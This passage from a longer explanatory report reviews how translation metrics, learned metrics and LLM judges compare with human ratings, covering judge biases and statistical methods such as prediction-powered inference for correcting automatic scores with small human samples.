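Wei and Jia's comparison depends heavily on their assumption that human ratings are unbiased. They treat the true human score as correct, even if it includes a mistake that all the raters share. BERTScore's 600 ratings therefore measure how well it predicts this crowd's average opinion.

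Suppose instead that the target is actual translation quality, and that the raters have a bias of their own. The squared error of their average is then the square of that bias plus the rating variance divided by n, and the break-even number becomes

n = rating variance / (metric bias² − rater bias²)

With a standard deviation of 25, a metric bias of 2 and a rater bias of 1.5, it takes 357 ratings to match the metric's error, instead of the 156 needed with unbiased raters. If the raters are at least as biased as the metric, the metric has the lower error at any number of ratings. This may have been true of some crowd ratings, since Wei and Jia cite a 2021 study in which metrics agreed with professional linguists better than crowd workers did.

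The assumption can also make a metric look less biased than it is. In the WMT data, raters judged how well each translation expressed the meaning of a reference translation, and BERTScore compares translations with references too. A mistake in the reference could mislead both, and the analysis would then show no bias. Wei and Jia acknowledge that what counts as true quality in their study depends on the rating protocol. In an earlier WMT campaign, the systems ranked differently when raters were asked about grammar than when they were asked about meaning.

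### Metrics trained on human ratings

Unlike BERTScore, learned translation metrics are trained on human ratings of translations, which WMT has collected over the years, to reduce bias. COMET-22, for example, turns the source sentence, the translation and a reference into lists of numbers, and learns to predict the score people would give from them.

Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, describe how they trained a more recent metric at Google. They had two main kinds of ratings to work with. Mostly non-expert raters had given overall scores from 0 to 100 for nearly 50 language pairs. For only seven pairs, professional translators had marked individual errors under a protocol called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), which generally counts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. The training went as follows:

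1. Juraska and colleagues started from Gemma 3, a multilingual language model with 12 billion parameters, and changed it to output a single number instead of text.
2. They trained it on the 0–100 scores, which they had standardised to put them on a common footing.
3. They continued with an equal mix of 0–100 scores and MQM scores, labelling each example so that the model could learn to predict either kind.
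4. In both stages they added artificial examples of bad translations that are rare in the real data, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source.
5. They chose the best version of the model by its agreement with human ratings from 2024, which they had kept out of the training data.

The cheaper ratings helped a little. Compared with training on MQM scores alone, the full procedure raised output-level accuracy from 54.7% to 55.7% for English to German and from 56.4% to 58.2% for Japanese to Chinese.

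Training a metric on many human ratings works a bit like averaging them. One rater's slip is unrelated to the text, so the metric can't learn to predict it on new translations. But the metric will learn a preference that most raters share, because that preference does depend on the text. A learned metric can therefore have much less random error than individual raters while keeping the biases they share.

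A learned metric can also have new biases on text unlike its training data. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a difficult test for learned metrics, with longer passages, harder source texts and several languages new to the campaign. In choosing the better of two translations of the same passage, chrF reached an average accuracy of 0.554, ahead of COMET-22 (0.539) and MetricX-25 (0.530). At the system level, chrF scored 0.789 and the two learned metrics about 0.71. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and can only partly explain it. One reason is that developers had tuned some of the translation systems to score well on learned metrics.

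Some of the metrics' mistakes were serious. Several systems translated into the wrong dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters where the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues used F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, to measure how well each metric identified translations that a human annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached 0.86, MetricX-25 reached 0.49 and COMET-22 reached 0.42. For Egyptian Arabic, the second annotator reached 0.98, while the two metrics reached 0.77 and 0.79. A control metric given only the source text, without the translation, reached 0.76.

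People do not have this advantage in every language. For Russian, the second annotator and MetricX-25 both scored only 0.13. But the Serbian and Arabic results show how a metric that did well on earlier systems can fail when a new system makes a new kind of mistake. A team that relied on a bias estimate from past campaigns would have had no warning.

### Human annotators ranked beside metrics

If metrics have less random error than people, they might match an expert's ratings better than another expert does. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested this on seven sets of translations from 2020 to 2024. For each set, they treated one group of MQM annotations as the truth and ranked the metrics and the other human annotations by how well they agreed with it. They made sure no person contributed to two competing groups of annotations,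 since people tend to agree with themselves.

They used two measures of agreement. The system-level measure, soft pairwise accuracy, compares statistical confidence as well as rank. For each pair of systems, it takes two p-values for one system being better than the other, one from the MQM annotations and one from the metric. The credit is 1 minus the absolute difference between them, so p-values of 0.03 and 0.40 give a credit of 0.63. The output-level measure is pairwise accuracy, which counts a tie as correct if the annotations and the metric agree on it.

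| Test set | System level: best human | System level: best metric | Output level: best human | Output level: best metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 96.5 | 86.8 | 58.9 | 51.7 |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 92.1 | 72.6 | 55.7 | 50.7 |
| 2022 English–German | 94.5 | 94.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 87.2 | 87.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| 2023 English–German | 93.5 | 94.5 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
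| 2023 Chinese–English | 95.5 | 93.2 | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 80.1 | 86.1 | 63.8 | 69.2 |

The human annotators were clearly ahead in 2020. From 2022 the best metrics mostly matched them at the system level, and from 2023 the best metrics were ahead at the output level. Most of these metrics were learned, though an LLM judge had the best system-level score in both 2023 sets. The comparison favors the metrics a little, because it sets the best of dozens of metrics against the best of at most a handful of human annotations.

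Rater noise alone could produce much of this pattern. If two raters measure the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.5, their scores will correlate at 0.5. A metric that has no random error, and would correlate at 0.8 with error-free ratings, will correlate with either rater at 0.8 × √0.5, or 0.57, which is more than the other rater does. But the average of four such raters has a reliability of 0.8 and would correlate with another single rater at √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.63, so a metric that beats one rater can still do worse than the average of several.

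Proietti and colleagues call it premature to infer that metrics have reached human parity. One of their reasons is that the output-level measure may favour metrics, which give continuous scores, over people, who give discrete ones. Their own results support this. When they took a different set of human ratings as the truth for the 2024 translations, the MQM annotations scored 34.6 at the output level, well below BLEU at 49.4. The likely reason is that MQM gives many translations the same score, since it is hard to believe that BLEU judges translations better than professional annotators do. The measure can treat small differences in a metric's scores as ties, but it can't break ties in human scores.

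They also suspect that some of the human annotations were poor. In the 2023 English–German set, most of the human annotators ranked no higher than BLEU at the system level, but that set had only 145 passages rated by every annotator, so the ranking may be unreliable. Leaving out three sets of annotations raised the number to 376, and the best metrics still ranked as high as the human annotators or higher.

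The translations may also have been too easy to tell apart by style. In 2024, a control metric that used only the translation, without the source or a reference, did about as well as the human annotator at the system level (78.5 against 80.1) and better at the output level. This metric could not measure accuracy, so the systems may have differed mainly in fluency. Humans might again outperform metrics on a harder test. Earlier studies found that metrics do worse on unfamiliar subjects and can miss errors such as a wrong number or gender.

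Their last reason is that a metric may rank higher without measuring translation quality any better. Developers train learned metrics on MQM scores, so a metric may rank higher because it has learned patterns specific to that protocol, or even to particular raters.

WMT's organisers still treat human ratings as more authoritative than automatic metrics. In 2025 they first published an automatic ranking of translation systems, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. They warned that it might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations, and said that a more reliable human ranking would replace it. WMT26 (2026) also used human ratings as the standard for judging metrics.

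The case for metrics may become harder to apply as translation systems improve, because minor errors increasingly decide which system is best, as Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. They compared professional annotators with four language models that marked errors in translations. For major errors, two annotators agreed at an F1 of 0.45, and the models agreed with annotators at 0.31 to 0.43. For minor errors, the annotators' agreement fell to 0.33 and the models' to between 0.12 and 0.17. These were general language models, and learned metrics might do better. But if learned metrics are also worse at detecting minor errors, their bias will be largest relative to the true difference when two good systems are close, which is also when a human study needs the most ratings.

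## The case for language models as judges

People who favour LLM judges argue that evaluators who use them don't have to choose between human ratings and older metrics. Unlike ROUGE-L, a language model can match two answers that mean the same thing in different words. It works from the same instructions for every answer, whereas each person on a panel has a slightly different standard, and it can mark thousands of answers overnight. An LLM judge also needs only written instructions, while a learned metric needs many human ratings first and may fail on text unlike its training data.

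### How LLM judging works

The judge receives a prompt with instructions, a question and one or more answers. It writes a verdict, and a script extracts the mark or the choice. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described the first three of these methods:

- In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie.
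- In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a mark, such as 7 out of 10.
- In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a correct answer.
- In rubric-based grading, the prompt lists separate criteria or describes what each mark means. The EuroExec checklists are a strict version, with a new list for every problem.

Pairwise comparison detects small differences better than grading each answer separately, and its results are less likely to shift when the judge model changes. However, the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems. Comparing 20 systems with each other takes 190 comparisons per question, while grading them separately takes 20 marks.

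A reference answer helps most when the judge might get the question wrong. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions with answers from two weak models, and ran each comparison in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials, sometimes on elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, though it often repeated the mistake in the answers it was grading. Having it solve the problem in a separate prompt and using that solution as the reference reduced the failures to 3.

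Pairwise judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so evaluators swap the order. Suppose the shop's engineers compare A and B on 500 questions. B wins in both orders on 200 questions, A wins in both orders on 150, and the judge picks whichever answer comes first on the other 150. If the engineers always put A first, A wins by 300 to 200. If they run both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties, as Zheng and colleagues did, B wins by 200 to 150. They could instead run each comparison once in random order, which halves the number of judgements but adds some random error. The 150 order-dependent verdicts would then split about evenly, and B would win by roughly 275 to 225.

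### Agreement with people in 2023

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups on subjects such as writing, maths and coding. Six models answered them, from LLaMA-13B, which had no training in conversation, to GPT-4. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The table shows how often two verdicts on the same pair agreed.

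| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| First answers, with ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Follow-up answers, without ties | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| Follow-up answers, with ties | 66% | 67% | 33% |

The 85% covers only the clearer cases because it excludes ties, including GPT-4's contradictory verdicts. This removed 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people on first answers. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Because the shop's engineers are comparing two versions of one assistant, they should expect something near the bottom of that range.

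When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's verdict. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have caught things they had overlooked, but an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict might also have persuaded some of them.

Zheng and colleagues also found that training LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations raised GPT-4's average mark for its answers from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but raised the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, only from 35.2 to 37.3. They infer that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. The trained model was probably more useful too, since the original had never learned to hold a conversation, but the mark doesn't show how much of the gain came from style and how much from usefulness.

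### Four kinds of reliability

An LLM judge has at least four kinds of reliability, depending on what counts as a repetition. The verdict may change when the same model judges again, when the answers appear in a different order, when the prompt is worded differently, or when a different model does the judging. A judge can be reliable in one of these ways and unreliable in another.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each mark 300 answers three times from 0 to 100 with a five-part rubric. LLaMA gave the same mark all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. Nine people also marked the answers, and the correlation with their average mark was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. Both judges were too generous, LLaMA by 23 points on average and Qwen by about 10.

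Random error can't explain these low correlations. The judges hardly varied between runs, and the human raters' marks correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so correcting for noise would barely change the result. The raters agreed far more than those in the rating studies described earlier, perhaps because the answers came from a small version of GPT-2, whose failures are easy to spot. The judges were much weaker than current ones, so these correlations are poor evidence of how well a current model would do.

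If a judge makes the same errors on every run, averaging several runs is of little use. When each pair of votes has an error correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of K votes is

variance of the average = variance of one vote × (1 + (K − 1) × ρ) / K

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated ρ, the correlation between a judge's repeated runs, on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers meant to be hard for judges. It was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. Five runs are equivalent to 1.04 independent ones at ρ = 0.95, and to about 1.3 at ρ = 0.7. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five. Combining different models also helped less than it would have with independent errors.

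Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order of two answers changes a language model's verdict, using pairs that GPT-3.5 had produced by answering the same question twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. The inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured the first answer. This is a hard test, because the two answers were sometimes so similar that people couldn't choose between them either.

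More recent judges are less affected by the order of the answers. On LLMBar, swapping the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts, but only 12% to 15% of the verdicts of four successive MiniMax models. Across the eight judges that Yang and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often (correlation −0.957). The newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts, so it is still worth swapping the answers.

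**Wording of the prompt.** *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* describes a test in which seven judges scored the same material with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Item response theory comes from exam research, where it separates the ability of pupils from the difficulty of questions. Here the calculation went as follows:

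1. A statistical model estimated one underlying quality for each output. It allowed each prompt version its own thresholds between one mark and the next.
2. For each version, the researchers calculated how much the estimated quality varied among outputs with the same mark. This spread is small if the judge sorts outputs cleanly.
3. They divided the standard deviation of the spread across versions by its mean. They counted a judge as consistent if the result, called C_V, was no more than 0.10.

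None of the seven judges was consistent on every criterion. GPT-4o had a C_V of 0.05 or 0.06 on three criteria for summaries but 0.29 on coherence. More detailed instructions usually helped. For dialogue naturalness, they reduced GPT-4o's C_V from 0.28 to 0.10, and also asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.01. But asking GPT-4o-mini for step-by-step reasoning raised its C_V from 0.21 to 0.47, so evaluators can't assume that a prompt that helps one judge will help another.

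C_V also doesn't detect a shift that affects every mark equally. If a new wording raised every mark by one point, outputs that shared a mark before would still share one, and C_V would be zero. This does no harm if the engineers score A and B with the same prompt, but it would mislead them if they scored A last month and edited the prompt before scoring B.

Yang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, testing four sizes of Qwen3 (1.7 to 32 billion parameters) and four MiniMax releases (M2 to M2.7). They also used GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro for reference in some experiments. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the human labels in each dataset.

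| Dataset | Smallest Qwen3 | Largest Qwen3 | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 0.463 | 0.678 | 0.900 (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM | 0.779 | 0.769 | 0.857 (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.625 | 0.688 | 0.742 (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict | 0.595 | 0.530 | 0.680 (GLM-5.1) |

A larger or newer judge was often no better. After correction for the number of tests, the only significant gains from one model to the next were between the smallest Qwen3 and the second smallest, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. Each MiniMax release differed from the one before it by at most 0.022 on the pairwise datasets.

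Two judges with the same accuracy can still give different verdicts. If each is right on 85% of pairs, they could disagree on as many as 30%. Engineers who change judges between testing model A and model B may therefore mistake a difference between the judges for an improvement in the model. They can avoid this by keeping A's answers and having the new judge mark those too.

### Length and self-preference

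A judge can pass all these tests and still favour long answers, because that preference is consistent. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then doubled the list by putting the reworded items before the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers on LLMBar, and their measure of length bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

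Length isn't always the main problem with model judges. In Tiwari's study, people gave slightly higher marks to longer answers, while Qwen gave slightly lower ones. Controlling for length changed the correlations between judges and people by less than 0.03, so length explained little of their disagreement.

Self-preference is harder to establish. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data could not settle the question. A proper test would need the same answer in two models' styles, and it is hard to change the style without changing the quality. Until someone has tested a judge for self-preference, the cautious choice is to use it only on systems unrelated to it. EuroExec, for example, used a DeepSeek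 model to judge six systems, none of which was a DeepSeek model.

### Judging professional work

The LLM judge in EuroExec matched the experts' ranking of models whose average quality differed noticeably. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, set a harder task, which was to choose the better of two proposals for research on AI safety. They built the test in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions.
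2. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of three proposals.
3. The four split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals on which one researcher reported strong confidence and gave scores at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

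The rating and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or about an hour for each pair that was kept. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the label. The scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time. Many of the comparisons combined one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's for the second, which probably lowers the figure a little. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

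The models did much worse, scoring from about 41% to 60%. Fable 5 scored highest, and all the others were within the range that guessing would produce, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leading models at the time on general tests of AI agents. Even 60% is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached about 60% in roughly two tests out of five. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, because its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

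Fable 5's errors were also systematic. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The rubric told researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations suggest that they often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, and the models that changed most also tended to score worst, even though each score averaged both orders.

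A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. This is a good reason not to treat the labels as the truth about which research would succeed. It does less to explain why the models agreed with the labels much less often than other researchers working under the same limits.

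### When people disagree too

Defenders of LLM judges reply that people also disagree with each other. On MT-bench, two people agree on only 81% of comparisons, so it makes little sense to reject GPT-4 for agreeing with them on 85%. Suppose that all the comparisons are equally hard, and that each person independently picks the majority's choice with the same probability. That probability must be about 0.89 for two people to agree 81% of the time, and GPT-4 must match the majority on about 94% of comparisons to agree with one person 85% of the time. On these assumptions, GPT-4 would predict the majority's choice better than a single person does.

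The reply depends on how closely people agree on the task in question.

| Task | Measure | Best judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers, without ties (Zheng and colleagues) | Agreement | 85% | 81% |
| Technical questions, Judge's Verdict (Yang and colleagues) | Kappa | 0.620 | 0.562 |
| Business advice (Arnal and colleagues) | Kendall's τ | 0.47–0.51 | 0.34–0.43 |
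| General instructions, PandaLM (Yang and colleagues) | Kappa | 0.753 | 0.920 |
| Safety research proposals (Baig and colleagues) | Agreement | 60% | 77% |
| GPT-2 answers (Tiwari) | Correlation | 0.340 | 0.967 |

The reply holds for the first three tasks and fails for the last three. Part of this is arithmetic, since it is much easier for a judge to beat a τ of 0.34 than a correlation of 0.967. The selection of examples matters as well. Yang and colleagues left out PandaLM pairs that most annotators had called a tie, and Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear preference. Both choices raise human agreement by removing close calls. A judge that still falls well short on the remaining pairs is missing differences that people recognise. (Whether matching people is enough to make a score valid is a separate question.)

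Human agreement can also be low because the raters were hurried or misread something. Before discussion, the safety researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs of proposals for the same question. A judge that guessed at random would have agreed with them about half the time, and so would have looked almost as good as an expert. After the researchers discussed their disagreements, agreement was 68% on the pairs where they reported strong confidence. The 53% figure was therefore at least partly a result of the conditions in which they worked, and evaluators who used it as the standard for the judge would have set that standard far too low.

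## The case for correcting automatic scores with human ratings

An automatic score with a consistent error can still be useful, because people can measure the error on a small sample and subtract it. On this view, automatic scores should reduce the number of human ratings an evaluation needs, not replace them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, contrasts this with the common practice of collecting some expert ratings, checking that an LLM judge agrees with them well enough, and then discarding the ratings and reporting only the judge's scores. Kim would keep both, using the judge's scores to help estimate how people would rate all the outputs, including those they haven't read.

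### Adjusting for a lucky sample

Suppose people rate 100 of version B's answers, chosen at random from several thousand. By chance, the sample may contain too many good answers, making the average rating too high. Nobody could tell this from the ratings alone. But a metric can score all the answers at almost no cost. If its average score is higher on the 100 than on the full set, the sample probably has too many good answers, and the engineers should lower their estimate. Statisticians call a metric used this way a control variate.

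Chaganty and colleagues worked out how much this helps. Let V be the variance between outputs and E the rater noise. With one rating for each of n outputs,

variance of the plain average = (V + E) / n

They rescaled the metric so that it had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over all the outputs, and then subtracted a multiple of it from each rating:

corrected estimate = average of (rating − c × metric score)

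Since the metric averages zero over all the outputs, the subtraction makes no difference on average, so even a bad metric adds no bias. The best value of c is the covariance between the metric and the ratings. The metric then accounts for a share r² of the variance between outputs, where r is its correlation with the average rating an output would get from unlimited raters. It can't account for rater noise. This leaves

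variance of the corrected estimate = (V × (1 − r²) + E) / n

Dividing the first variance by the second, and writing g for E / V, gives

data efficiency = (1 + g) / (1 − r² + g)

Data efficiency is the number of ordinary ratings that each corrected rating is worth. With r = 0.7 and no rater noise (g = 0), it is 1 / 0.51 = 1.96, so 100 corrected ratings give as precise an estimate as 196 ordinary ones. If rater noise is as large as the real differences between outputs (g = 1), data efficiency falls to 2 / 1.51 = 1.32. Even a perfect metric can't raise it above (1 + g) / g, which is 2 when g = 1. Chaganty and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method using the same ratings and metric has a lower worst-case variance.

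The table shows the values of g that they measured, with the ceiling that each implies for a perfect metric.

| What crowd workers assessed | g | Highest possible data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: fluency | 1.23 | 1.81 |
| Summaries: redundancy | 0.61 | 2.64 |
| Summaries: overall quality | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Summaries: amount of correction needed | 0.36 | 3.78 |
| Answers: correct by any source paragraph | 0.95 | 2.05 |
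| Answers: average over source paragraphs | 0.91 | 2.10 |

The real metrics fell far short of these ceilings. Their data efficiency was between about 1.08 and 1.15, which means 7% to 13% fewer human ratings were needed.

The saving was small because the metric correlated weakly with single human ratings. Rearranging the formula gives the share of ratings saved as r² / (1 + g), which is the square of that correlation, so a saving of 7% to 13% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.27 to 0.36. Saving half the ratings would take a correlation of 0.71, which even a perfect metric can't reach if a single rating has a reliability below 0.5.

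Reducing rater noise raises the saving. When workers corrected the summaries instead of grading them, g fell from 1.00 to 0.36, and for one system the data efficiency rose from 1.06 to 1.15. But correcting a summary cost more than grading one, so a larger percentage saving can still come with a higher total cost. If a metric had r = 0.7 under both methods, estimating a system's average by correction would cost about 50% more than by grading, for the same precision relative to the spread of quality.

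### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a more general method called prediction-powered inference (PPI). It combines a small sample that has both human and automatic scores with a large sample that has only automatic ones.

Suppose an LLM judge passes 78% of 10,000 of B's answers. On another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, the judge passes 80% and people pass 70%. The judge is therefore about 10 points too generous, and the corrected pass rate is

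78% − (80% − 70%) = 68%

The judge's leniency cancels out. If it had passed 10 points more in both samples, the answer would still be 68%.

How precise the result is depends on how often the judge and the people disagree on individual answers. Suppose the 200 answers divide like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 134 | 6 |
| People fail | 26 | 34 |

The 200 human ratings alone would give an estimate of 70% with a standard error of 3.2 points. PPI gives 68% with a standard error of 2.8 points. Almost all of that error comes from estimating the judge's bias on only 200 answers, so having the judge mark another 100,000 would barely reduce it.

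With a poor judge, this simple version of PPI can do worse than the human ratings alone. If the judge still passed 80% of answers but chose them at random, the standard error would rise to 4.3 points, because the correction would add the judge's noise to the raters'. A tuning weight prevents this:

corrected rate = human rate + weight × (judge's rate on the 10,000 − judge's rate on the 200)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 uses only the human ratings. The best weight is the covariance between the judge's verdicts and people's, divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts, with a small adjustment for the sizes of the two samples. Here it is about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 68.7% with a standard error of 2.6 points. Getting the same precision from human ratings alone would take about 309 ratings. For an average score like this one, PPI with a tuned weight is equivalent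 to the method of Chaganty and colleagues.

### Correcting by the judge's error rates

An older correction comes from medical testing, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 134 / 140 = 0.957. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 34 / 60 = 0.567. The judge's overall pass rate mixes the good answers it passes with the bad answers it misses, and solving for the true rate gives

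true rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the 10,000 answers, this is (0.78 + 0.567 − 1) / (0.957 + 0.567 − 1), or about 66.2%. The table compares the methods on the same data.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 78.0% | 0.4 |
| Human ratings alone | 70.0% | 3.2 |
| PPI | 68.0% | 2.8 |
| PPI with a tuned weight | 68.7% | 2.6 |
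| Sensitivity and specificity | 66.2% | 4.4 |

The judge alone has by far the smallest standard error, but its estimate is probably off by about 10 points. The sensitivity-specificity correction is less precise than using the human ratings alone. It divides by 0.52, which nearly doubles any error in the numerator, and it doesn't directly use the 70% pass rate from human raters in the sample.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that this correction always has a larger variance than PPI in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. The votes compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes for each pair. They used a random tenth of the votes for the correction, had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge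 the rest, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits.

Each method produced 90% confidence intervals, which should contain the true win rate in 90% of splits. The uncorrected judges' intervals never contained it in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. Intervals from PPI with a tuned weight contained it in close to 90% of splits and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The sensitivity-specificity correction produced intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which are nearly useless because a win rate can only lie between 0 and 1.

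Chen and colleagues don't compare these results with results from the human votes alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes would give an interval about 0.25 wide, so the judges seem to have contributed nothing here. They judged these answers poorly. In half of the combinations, their sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.14, while guessing would give 1.

PPI needs new human ratings for every model. The older correction might not, because if a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one model to the next, evaluators can measure them once and reuse them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing them can give badly wrong results. Suppose people would pass 70% of B's answers and 72% of the answers from a new version, C. C's bad answers are easier to spot, so the judge fails 70% of them, compared with 57% of B's. It then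 passes 80% of B's answers and 77% of C's. If evaluators apply B's sensitivity and specificity to both, they get 70% for B and 65% for C. People would rate C 2 points higher than B, but the raw scores put it 3 points lower and the corrected scores put it 5 points lower.

Fiedler found a similar problem when comparing two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions from an exam benchmark. Fiedler measured a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. One judge, Gemma 4, scored 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. In one comparison, sharing the judge's error rates between the models gave a negative difference with high confidence when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model before sharing error rates, but this requires some of the labelling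 that sharing was meant to avoid.

### When the judge is no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on all such corrections when each output is either right or wrong. If the judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then the squared correlation between verdicts and truth is at most 0.5. An unbiased method can then at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many outputs the judge marks.

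To see where the limit of two comes from, suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 1,000 wrong, and the judge also makes 1,000 mistakes. At best, the judge fails every wrong answer, and all its mistakes are correct answers that it also fails. It then fails 2,000 answers, half of them correct. The squared correlation is 0.44, and 100 human labels are worth 180. If half the judge's mistakes are instead wrong answers that it passes, the squared correlation is 0.20 and 100 labels are worth about 125. If all its mistakes are wrong answers that it passes, it passes everything and adds no information. If the judge keeps making as many mistakes as the model, the best-case value of 100 labels approaches 200 as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. The limit therefore holds even for a judge that is almost always right, provided the model is right at least as often.

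Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the best possible gain was below a factor of two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. With this change, the gain from Llama 3.1 405B slightly exceeded a factor of two when it judged a model about 5% less accurate than itself, but not when it judged a stronger one.

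The limit is higher when the judge is better than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, the maximum gain from PPI rises from twofold to fourfold. A team that uses a leading model to judge a small one may therefore need less than half as many human labels. The same applies to anyone whose outputs are much easier to check than to produce. Developers of the strongest models are in the opposite position, because their newest model may well be better than any available judge.

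The theorem rarely applies to a comparison between two similar versions, because the "score" is then the share of comparisons that B wins, which is close to 50%, and most judges agree with people more often than that. The gain can still be small. If people prefer each version half the time and the judge errs equally in both directions, the squared correlation, and so the share of human votes saved, is (2a − 1)², where a is the judge's rate of agreement with people. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time on closely matched models. That rate would save only 16% of the human votes, while a rate of 85% would save 49%.

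### Evidence from translation

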